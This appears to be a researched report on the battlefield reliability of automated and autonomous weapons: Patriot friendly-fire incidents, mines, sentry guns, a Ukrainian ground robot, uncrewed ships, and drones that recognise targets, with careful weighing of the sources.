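Hawley wrote in 2017 that two out of 11 ballistic-missile engagements were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board's figures confirm the total, but not all 11 were ballistic-missile engagements. US Patriots engaged nine real ballistic missiles and two aircraft. The system mistook one aircraft for a ballistic missile and the other, the Tornado, for an anti-radiation missile. Only ten of the engagements were therefore with supposed ballistic missiles, and one of those ten was friendly fire. Hawley's 2007 report had described the 11 correctly.

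Ding gives a higher rate, three incidents in 12 engagements, by including a case from 25 March 2003, when a Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery. No one was hurt. This was friendly fire, but the Patriot did not shoot, so the case does not belong in a count of its engagements. The usual figure of 18% is therefore right, although there were too few engagements to estimate the true rate precisely.

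Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could cause a loss. It also criticised the largely automatic way crews operated the system. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

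### Competing explanations

Hawley blames unearned trust and poor training. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace, where fixed rules work poorly for ambiguous objects. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army reversed this guidance after the apparent successes of 1991, and then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley had warned against this in a 1992 working paper. After the losses of 2003, a member of the investigating team said that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

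This explanation suits 2003 well. The tactical director's order makes sense only if the director was not fully aware of which mode the system was in, and the Army's own board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills". The Army's confidence in 2003 had also grown out of a success rate from the 1991 war that GAO had found unsupported.

Dhahran is a poorer fit because the computer never gave the crew a bad recommendation to accept. If anyone trusted the system too much, it was the officials who assumed that no battery would run long enough for the error to matter.

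Ding traces the failures further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing controls, leaves faults hidden because designers do not know how crews will use the system, and lets known faults survive because it is too late to redesign anything. Hawley recalled that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army had already paid for the panel and fielded it anyway.

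Ding sees Dhahran as evidence of the distance between engineers and crews. The engineers had a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect batteries to run for so long. This explanation is persuasive about February 1991 but less so about the original design, because soldiers who advised the designers in the 1970s might well have said that a battery would move every few hours, as was planned for Europe. The process was also fairly flexible once the war began. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict and released this correction five days after the Israeli data arrived, although it took another ten days to reach Dhahran.

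The evidence for Ding's theory is stronger for the 2003 failures. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the developers had not fully corrected the problem and the Army had not covered it in crew training. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had exposed problems in telling friend from foe. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that no one had properly repaired the encrypted identification system, even though many exercises had shown that it performed poorly.

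Still, late testing alone can hardly explain why a fault lasted for a decade and through several upgrades. Coyle's explanation, that identification had not been a priority, seems at least as good. Software development also cannot explain the Tornado's silent transponder or the codes that nobody loaded.

Hawley and Ding hold similar views. Both criticise a process in which information flows from requirements to testing but never back. However, Ding relies on Hawley for much of the Patriot evidence, so their agreement should not count as two independent findings.

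The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and each failure sets off the next before people can step in. The F/A-18 loss fits this theory closely. Interference created a false track, a second crew seemed to confirm it, and an order to prepare led to a launch because of a precaution that commanders had added after the loss of the Tornado.

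Dhahran does not fit Perrow's theory at all. A single error grew at a steady rate there, and anyone with the Israeli data could have predicted roughly when it would become critical. The Tornado shootdown fits partly, because many small failures coincided, but testers had already seen the Patriot misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. The theory also gives no accident rate, and a commander who accepts that accidents will happen still needs to know whether to expect one in ten engagements or one in ten thousand.

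Other researchers reply that some organisations run dangerous and complex systems with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations, and the usual examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff watch for small signs of trouble, learn from failures and let the person who knows most about a problem deal with it. Hawley judged that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

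The Israeli data suggest that a better organisation could have prevented the failure at Dhahran, though Ding maintains that it could not. Israeli commanders attached recorders to their Patriots and passed on the data that revealed the drift. American commanders had the same system and portable recorders too, but chose not to use the recorders for fear of shutting the system down.

The theory is harder to apply to 2003. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. Experience might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, since waiting would probably have been enough, but waiting is dangerous if the symbol on the screen is a real missile. High-reliability organisations also get constant practice, whereas US Patriots fired at only 11 targets during the invasion. A good safety record in one part of a force does not always extend to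 the rest. Carrier flight decks are a standard example of high reliability, yet the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own carrier group in 2024, after what Air Force Times described as a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

None of these theories explains all three cases. In all three, however, people in the Army's software and testing offices knew about the type of fault before it killed anyone, and the crews did not learn of it in a form they could use. In 1991 the crews received a warning with no number in it, and in 2003 they had been trained to trust the system.

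### What the Army changed, and whether it worked

The clock error was the easiest problem to fix. The corrected software compensated for it, and GAO's auditors checked the key calculations. The Army also ran an endurance test to look for other faults that might appear when the system ran for a long time.

The first response to the losses of 2003 came after the F/A-18 was shot down, when the Air Force barred the Patriot batteries from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more in that war, so the absence of further friendly fire shows only that the restriction held. The restriction also weakened the defence against ballistic missiles. Hawley notes that these often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and that it was lucky no more came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

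A more lasting change was a control setting called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so crews no longer need to put launchers on standby. On Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss, the setting would probably have prevented it, because an order to ready the launchers would not have fired a missile. It would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew looked at the wrong symbol and chose to fire.

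The Army also added checks on decisions to fire and rewrote some of its training. Trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right.

The evidence that all this worked is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. In 2006 the Army tested new software that it had written largely to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley's team, which took part, reported that friendly-fire errors like those of the war were still "all-too-frequent". The soldiers in the test had not reached their training goals, so the results do not show how the software would have performed with a skilled crew, though they may fairly represent how the Patriot performed with the crews it actually had. The request to release the software nevertheless left out most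 of these problems.

Training improved less than the equipment. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school built a trial course that made operators practise hard cases with expert instructors, with good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. The Army's personnel system also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became expert. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, concluded from a later test that the Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. His finding is especially useful because most of the other evidence comes from Hawley, who worked on the reforms and had long argued for them.

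In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. More recent combat does little to settle whether the changes worked, because the Army's tally of Iranian missiles and drones does not give separate figures for the Patriot. Friendly fire brought down a US F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran*, but that loss counts against the Patriot only if a Patriot fired the shot.

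## How have weapons performed where no person was present?

Patriot crews were at their controls during every failure in 1991 and 2003, whereas mines, border sentry guns, armed ground robots and some uncrewed ships work with nobody beside them. Of these four, only mines routinely attack without a person's order. Someone at a distance normally decides when the others fire, so they are weaker evidence of how weapons perform alone than they might seem.

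### Mines

Mines are the oldest weapons that are left unattended and trigger themselves. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) sets rules for land mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. It defines a mine as a munition built to go off when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near. The trigger may be a simple pressure plate or tripwire, while many sea mines respond to a ship's magnetism or noise. A farmer's foot sets off a pressure plate just as a soldier's does. No operator is present when the mine explodes, and ordinarily nobody can stop it.

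Mines can remain dangerous for decades without maintenance, which is true of few other weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines, which are set off by a person, and requires its members to clear them. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 32 members with clearance deadlines still running, and 26 of them have been clearing mines for 20 years or more.

It is much harder to say how often mines hit their intended targets. Armies rarely publish their losses to mines, and a minefield can also succeed because the enemy avoids it, in which case there are no explosions to count.

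The evidence on how well these weapons spare people is much clearer, and it shows that they do so badly. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on that year's Landmine Monitor. About 84% were civilians, and half of those civilians were children. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, which adds up to 44 fewer people than the ABC News total.

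Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total, the highest since 2020, to new use and production of antipersonnel mines. This explanation fits Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines and the monitors recorded 1,891 casualties. It fits Syria less well, because casualties there rose by more than half to 1,602 as people went home after the fall of the Assad government, and many of them came across explosives left over from earlier fighting.

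These totals are imperfect evidence about mines because they include casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when they should have, whereas a mine that kills a farmer has worked as designed. The 2024 figures separate the two better. Landmine Monitor attributes 2,077 of that year's 6,279 casualties to improvised mines and 1,540 to manufactured antipersonnel mines. Together these make up about 58% of the total, and anti-vehicle mines would add to that. The civilian share does not measure how often mines err, because military casualties are probably undercounted. Even so, mines injure thousands of civilians a year, so they cannot be said to perform well on their own, even if they explode reliably.

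The protocol deals with the problem by requiring either that people stay and guard the mines or that the mines stop working by themselves. Soldiers may lay long-lived antipersonnel mines by hand only inside a marked area that military personnel monitor and that a fence or other barrier closes to civilians. They must also clear the mines before they abandon the area, unless another state's forces take over the duty. There is an exception if enemy action forces them out, which is when they are most likely to leave a minefield behind.

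Antipersonnel mines must have two mechanisms if they are laid outside such areas or scattered by aircraft, artillery or missiles. A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up after a set time. The backup is self-deactivation, in which a component the mine needs to work, such as a battery, runs out for good. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN disarmament office, describes both as compulsory for all mines delivered from a distance, but the treaty itself requires them for anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible".

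The protocol's technical annex sets the reliability limits for antipersonnel mines. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. For 10,000 activated mines, this means:

10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 mines that may remain after 30 days

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mines that may still work after 120 days

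If 1,000 mines remain and none of them self-destructs late, the backup must disable at least 990, or 99%. The annex sets no limit on live mines for the days in between, so a design could leave up to 1,000 on the ground for most of three months and still comply. The 990 disabled mines still contain explosive, and nobody can tell by looking which ten are live, so clearance teams must treat every mine they find as dangerous.

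These limits apply to a mine's design, and results in the field can be worse. US forces used roughly 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put their reliability at 99.99%, which would mean that about a dozen failed to self-destruct. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait had found well over a thousand that had not self-destructed. Some of these may never have armed properly, and so fall outside the annex's count of activated mines, but someone still had to remove them.

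The limits also cover only whether a mine stops working in time, so a mine that meets them can still kill a child on its second day. They do little about improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves and which caused more casualties in 2024 than factory-made mines.

### Sentry guns in Korea and Gaza

A sentry gun monitors a fixed strip of ground with cameras and heat sensors. The best-known example is the SGR-A1, which the South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006 for the border with North Korea. It can detect and track a person without human help, and it has a microphone and loudspeaker for demanding a password. The South Korean army began testing it on the border in 2010.

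Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 can also fire by itself. Early descriptions mention an automatic mode, but a company spokesman told reporters in 2010 that the guns could carry out surveillance automatically but not fire automatically at what they detected. Both may be true if the company removed or disabled the function before the trial. The guns were reportedly used in a semi-automatic arrangement, in which the machine raised the alarm and a soldier in a command post decided whether to shoot.

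Another South Korean manufacturer, DoDAAM, was more open about this choice. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the first version of their Super aEgis II gun could fire automatically, but that all their customers had asked for safeguards. After that, an operator had to enter a password to unlock the gun and approve the shot. These customers, who included armed forces, had good reason to want fewer sentries on night duty, but they still wanted a person to decide whether to fire.

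Civilians hardly ever enter the strip between the two armies on the Korean border, so an automatic gun there seems to pose little risk to them, but some of the people who cross are defectors. A North Korean soldier ran to the South under fire at Panmunjom in 2017, and a gun that shot at every figure coming from the north would kill people like him. There is no public record of how well the Korean guns distinguish defectors from attackers, or of the guns having shot anyone. Their years on the border are therefore evidence of their readiness at most, and the army has not published figures for that.

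Israel's guns on the Gaza border have been used in combat. The Israeli company Rafael built the system, Sentry Tech, which entered service in about 2008. Its machine guns sit in armoured turrets along the fence, and soldiers in a control room watch the cameras and fire by remote control. Israeli officers told *Defense News* in 2007 that they hoped one day to remove people from the process, but wanted a person to approve each shot at first. Later press accounts still describe an operator who fires with a commander's permission, and report that the guns have killed people near the fence whom the military described as militants. The military has not released a tally of shots, hits and mistakes. The missing figures matter more here than in Korea because farmers and protesters also come near the fence.

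The guns faced their hardest test on 7 October 2023, when Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on some of them and on the towers that carried signals along the border. Thousands of attackers then broke through. The guns' record over about fifteen years of service gave little indication that this could happen, because no earlier attack had struck so many parts of the system at once.

An automatic mode could not have helped a gun that a drone had already destroyed. It might have let a gun that had lost only its link keep firing, but within hours the attackers were taking hostages across the same fence into Gaza.

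### The robot that held a position for 45 days

The Droid TW 12.7 is a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced in December 2025 that one had gone on combat duty for 45 consecutive days and suppressed every Russian attempt to break through. No Ukrainian soldier died holding the position, according to the statement quoted in Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days*.

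No one was beside the robot, but people controlled it throughout. The corps said that operators did so from a shelter. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the "AI system directly engaged enemy forces", but nothing in the unit's accounts supports this. Those accounts are consistent with RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), which describes ground robots as mostly remotely operated, with some automatic functions such as highlighting enemy positions.

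A corps spokesperson gave the clearest description of how the defence worked, in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*. Drones watched the area continuously. When they confirmed a threat, the operator, about 10 kilometres away, received a signal and fired the machine gun. Software may have helped with the watching. The Ukrainian outlet NV describes a DevDroid system that alerts an operator to heat or movement, so nobody has to watch the screen all day, but the operator still identifies the target and shoots.

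The robot was alone at its post, but it was part of a defence that included several other weapons and their crews. DevDroid's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, said in 24 Канал's *Сам проти російської піхоти* (2026) that the robot's machine-gun fire forced Russian infantry to lie down, and that grenade launchers or small attack drones then finished them off.

The robot regularly left its post during the 45 days, though the unit's commander, who uses the call sign Makar, gave two different accounts of how often. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that Makar told the makers it drove out each day to a contested crossroads and withdrew under cover each evening. In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, Makar said that it served at several positions and left every two days for about four hours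 so that a crew could recharge it, reload it and service the gun. Spare batteries later cut this to two hours.

The two accounts give very different totals for the robot's time on duty. Forty-five days contain 1,080 hours. A four-hour break in every 48 would leave about 990 hours on duty, less the driving time. If the robot worked only by day, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, the total would be about 540. On either account, it never went more than about two days without someone handling it, so its record is evidence of endurance only over periods up to that length.

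The dates do not agree either. The corps spokesperson placed the mission in the summer of 2025, and Poritskyi placed it in the summer of 2024. Kyiv Post gives late October and early November 2025, citing a Ukrainian report of 15 November, but that leaves fewer than 45 days for the mission. Business Insider reports that Makar's company was formed only in September 2025, which casts doubt on both summer dates. Perhaps the accounts combine several deployments.

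The sources are also closely connected. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* shows that the story began with an interview published by DevDroid, which sells the robot for $26,000 to $29,000. A second officer from the same brigade confirmed the report to Kyiv Post. Khomenko, in *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*, adds that several Russian attempts to destroy the robot failed, but this too rests on the Ukrainian side's account. A remotely fired gun could plausibly have held off small infantry attacks for several weeks, but the public evidence does not establish how many attacks there were or how large they were.

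A famous success is also weak evidence of how robots usually perform. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying that in some conditions Russian drones and rough terrain stop ground robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a group attack that Russian drones defeated. Attacking is harder than defending because the robots must cross open ground, so that attack cannot be fairly compared with the 45-day defence. Still, nobody has published how many robots Ukraine sent to hold positions and lost within a day, and without that number the 45 days cannot be turned into a success rate.

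Ukrainian ground robots are becoming less dependent on their drivers. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports a claim by the manufacturer Tencore that AI drove its vehicles for 17 hours near the front. This would be an advance, because jamming can cut a robot's radio link to its driver and shrapnel can cut a cable. The claim concerns only driving, and the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because children and elderly people still live in the areas where the army fights.

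In an interview with Liuksikov (2025), *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, the commander, Makar, said that robots move people away from the most dangerous place but do not replace them. Makar added that people must still operate, maintain and improve the machines. The evidence from the 45 days supports this description of what the Droid achieved.

### Uncrewed ships on long voyages

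An uncrewed ship crossing an ocean cannot return every two days for a new battery, so the US Navy has had to find out how long engines, pumps and navigation software can run unattended. Its trials give better figures for endurance than the ground robots do.

In an early trial, the 132-foot experimental vessel Sea Hunter sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back in 2018 and 2019. Leidos, which developed it, said that nobody was aboard except for very short visits. An escort ship followed, and people crossed from it to check the electrical and propulsion systems. The voyage showed that software could navigate across an ocean, but because of these checks, it did not show that the machinery could run without sailors.

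The Pentagon's Overlord programme, started in 2018, converted commercial supply ships to sail autonomously. Ranger sailed about 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf of Mexico to California in 2020, and the Pentagon reported that it was in autonomous mode for 97% of the voyage. Nomad repeated the journey in 2021 over 4,421 nautical miles, with 98% in autonomous mode. If these shares refer to distance, people steered Ranger for about 140 nautical miles and Nomad for about 90, including the passage through the Panama Canal.

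However, both ships had people aboard. "Autonomous mode" refers only to how a ship is steered, so a ship can be in this mode while an engineer fixes a leak below deck. The percentages therefore don't measure how many faults the crew repaired, which a navy would need to know before sending a ship out with no one aboard.

The longest test came in 2023 and early 2024, when Ranger, Sea Hunter and two similar vessels spent about five months in the Pacific and visited Japan and Australia. The Navy reported that they traveled a total of 46,651 nautical miles, an average of nearly 11,700 each. That is a respectable distance for experimental ships, but they stopped in ports where people could service them, and the larger ones again carried small crews. A published log of breakdowns and interventions would be better evidence of their performance than the distance they covered.

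Congress had already recognized that machinery was the weak point. In a law passed at the start of 2021, it required the Navy to show, before buying any of a planned class of large uncrewed ships, that their engines and generators could run for 720 hours (30 days) without human help. Some engines have since passed such tests on land, where waves, salt and fouled intakes don't affect them.

Defiant is a more direct attempt to do without people. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had the 180-foot ship designed without bunks, a bridge or passageways, so no crew can live aboard to keep it running. The designers instead gave it spare capacity so that it could lose some equipment and continue at reduced performance. The programme aimed for up to a year at sea without maintenance, but the ship had not yet begun its long endurance trial when DARPA christened it in August 2025.

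Tests of smaller craft show that miscommunication between people and software can cause accidents even when the boats are not firing. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one naval drone boat stalled during a test off California and another ran into it. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

Weapons have played a small part in the long-voyage trials. In September 2021 the Pentagon released a video of Ranger launching an SM-6, a missile Navy ships later used in the Red Sea, from a container on its deck. People controlled the launch, which was a planned test, and Navy officials have said that people will continue to make such decisions. There is no public report of any of these ships firing a weapon without a person's order. Ukraine's much smaller naval drones have sunk Russian warships, but operators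 on shore steer them to the target by video link, so their success also depended partly on people.

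## How well do weapons that recognise their own targets perform in current wars?

Most small attack drones depend on a video link to an operator, as Ukraine's naval drones do, and jamming often cuts that link. Russia and Ukraine have therefore fitted many drones with software that follows or recognises targets in the camera's picture. Drones with this software seem to perform well when they follow a target that a person has already chosen, though nobody has published the counts behind the figures usually cited. There is much less evidence about weapons that find and attack targets on their own, and most of it comes from wreckage that Ukrainian investigators examined.

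### How learned recognition works

The Phalanx applies speed and course criteria that people wrote, so an engineer can work out in advance how the gun will treat a given object. A tank is harder to define by such criteria, so developers collect many pictures, label what each one shows, and let a program adjust itself until its answers match the labels. The finished program scores each object in a new picture for every category it has learned, such as "truck" or "tank", based on how closely the object resembles the training pictures. Engineers cannot find the program's mistakes by reading its rule for what a tank looks like, because no one wrote such a rule.

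In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching the ground below them to stored pictures, according to a study by the Ukrainian Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026). That method only has to confirm one known place, whereas learned recognition has to deal with objects and scenes that nobody photographed beforehand.

Target recognition can fail when battlefield scenes differ from the training pictures. A program that has seen mostly intact vehicles in summer fields may misjudge a burnt-out one in snow, and may still give its wrong answer a high confidence score. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report based on dozens of interviews, found that recognition worked well in controlled conditions but was less accurate in real fighting because of fog, darkness, deception and dense towns. Developers responded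 by retraining their programs often.

GIGA (2026), a German research institute, argues that weapons that keep learning during operations change unpredictably, which would make any legal review before deployment meaningless. The argument does not cover programs that developers train beforehand, because these stay fixed in flight. Frequent retraining still causes a milder form of the problem, because one version's good record may not hold for the next.

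The surroundings also affect how often such a weapon is wrong. Suppose a program correctly marks 95% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles as military. These figures are invented, but they show the effect:

| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct marks | Wrong marks | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front | 100 | 900 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
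| Far behind it | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

The program is equally accurate at the front and far behind it, but most of the vehicles it marks far behind the front are civilian. Guns defending ships at sea seldom have this problem.

### Following, suggesting and choosing

News reports about "AI drones" often mix up three functions:

| Function | Who chooses the target? | Reported examples |
|---|---|---|
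| Keeping hold of a target | A person, before the final approach | Most Ukrainian drones with machine guidance; the Russian Lancet; ordinary versions of the Russian Molniya |
| Suggesting targets | A person, from objects the software marks | Ukrainian recognition software such as ZIR |
| Finding and attacking a target alone | The software, within an area or near a destination that people set | The Russian V2U without a radio link; the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia in 2026 |

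In the first case, a pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen, and the software flies the last stretch even if the link fails. Directive 3000.09 would class such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, describes the Lancet as attacking targets that a reconnaissance drone has spotted and people at a ground station have selected. The Molniya is much cheaper, with about 2,200 reported launches in September 2025. Its ordinary guidance follows whatever the operator has marked, without classifying it as a tank or anything else.

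Target locking and final guidance are comparatively easy to add to a cheap drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists both among the specific, predictable tasks that machine learning can often handle without much computing power.

Software that suggests targets has more influence, because it directs the operator's attention. CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans among the targets ZIR can mark, along with infantry, tanks and artillery. Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, makes software that coordinates groups of drones and leaves a person to approve the strikes. According to a Reuters report carried by Kyiv Post in July 2024, it had been used in combat only in experimental trials. CSIS reports that the distance at which Ukrainian software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat. The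 longer range gives an operator more time to consider a suggestion, but it doesn't show how many suggestions are correct.

A program that already marks vehicles for a person to approve, and can steer toward them, may need no new ability to recognise targets in order to attack alone. This also makes it difficult to tell from a video which function a drone was using. Russian reports credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested that software had guided the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. A Russian blogger also claimed that Ukrainian drones were locking onto people's faces, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* quotes a Ukrainian channel that saw only a drone firing an explosive charge from about ten metres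 away.

### Where the hit rates come from

According to CSIS's 2025 report on Ukraine, pilots hit their targets with 10% to 20% of small attack drones, and machine guidance raises this to 70% to 80%. These often-quoted figures are for drones that complete an attack on a target a person has chosen, so they don't measure how well weapons that choose their own targets perform.

CSIS did not count any strikes. It says several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies "agreed that these figures are correct". The report does not state the number of flights, the dates, any breakdown by type of target or who recorded the results. Some of the companies CSIS interviewed sell guidance systems.

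Similar figures had appeared in the Reuters report of July 2024. Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence companies, said that most units hit their targets with 30% to 50% of their drones and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. He predicted that AI would raise hit rates to around 80%. Within eight months, CSIS reported a similar rate as a result already achieved, and its interviewees may have been either describing their own experience or repeating Makarchuk's forecast.

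The rate was still a prediction in November 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, another Reuters report. By then the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had delivered more than 10,000 units of software that flies a drone to a target the pilot has selected. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, could name only three tanks that the software had definitely helped destroy, along with many strikes on supply targets. He said that jamming around valuable targets often prevented anyone from seeing the result. This makes any hit rate hard to establish, because when the video cuts out before impact, a unit without a second drone to see what happened has to guess or leave the flight out of the count.

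The improvement also depends on which pilots are used for comparison. Elsewhere in its report, CSIS puts success at 10% to 15% for most missions with small, cheap drones and at 30% to 50% for highly skilled pilots. Machine guidance at 70% to 80% would succeed roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as a highly skilled pilot, and up to eight times as often as a pilot who succeeds 10% of the time. CSIS's summary of "three to four times" fits only the upper end of its 10% to 20% range.

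A hit doesn't necessarily destroy the target, either. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning that a drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weak points. If AI guidance made half of a fleet three or four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet would score about 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Breaking Defense (2025) inferred "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" from Ukraine's plan to put AI guidance on half of its new drones, but the rest of that increase would have to come from more drones or deadlier hits.

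CSIS also reports that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the hit rates, since a unit that hits 12% of the time needs about eight drones per hit on average, and one that hits 75% of the time needs about 1.3. But the drone counts and the hit rates may be the same estimate in different forms.

Machine guidance probably helps a great deal where jamming is heavy. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said of a strike 20 kilometres away, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". The newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of machine guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. Armies under this much pressure would be unlikely to adopt it so widely if it made no difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

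### Have these weapons chosen their own targets?

The Israeli Harpy has long attacked radars without an operator choosing each one, but it homes in on radio signals that few civilian objects give off. The first widely reported case of a drone that might have used a camera to find its own target came from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated the year before. The panel added that the autonomous systems could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

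The Kargu-2 was apparently in Libya, but this wording doesn't establish that one chose its own target there. The first sentence covers several kinds of weapon, and "remotely engaged" could well describe an operator's attack. The second describes how the weapons were programmed but doesn't identify an occasion when one attacked without a link to its operator. The panel did not name anyone killed by a Kargu-2 in such an attack, and the manufacturer says that operators carry out the drone's strikes.

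Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut, then found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that this was a single test about two years earlier, and Toggweiler's *Ukraine* adds that the drones destroyed a truck. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially fields no weapons of this kind. The claim comes from someone who sells drones, and it includes no figure for how many of the ten found a proper target.

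The evidence is stronger for the Russian V2U. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said the drone's key feature was the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called the drone a significant advance if the reports were true. An operator could also fly the V2U by video (Calibre Defence, *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*), so a successful strike did not show that the software had picked the target.

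CSIS reports that V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile networks, but that those recovered in October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have chosen their targets after launch. The later drones might have flown to a preset location, but they also carried recognition software, and CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

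CSIS's most striking example is less convincing. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as the drones' own decision, but V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

By July 2026, CSIS was using firmer language. It wrote that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" but also that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true if CSIS was using a different definition of autonomy in each. A V2U that people send to an area, where it picks a vehicle to hit, would count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 but not as end-to-end autonomous, because people planned part of the mission. The directive's definition is the relevant one here, and under it CSIS was probably right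 about Russia, though its published evidence better supported saying that Russia was likely fielding such systems.

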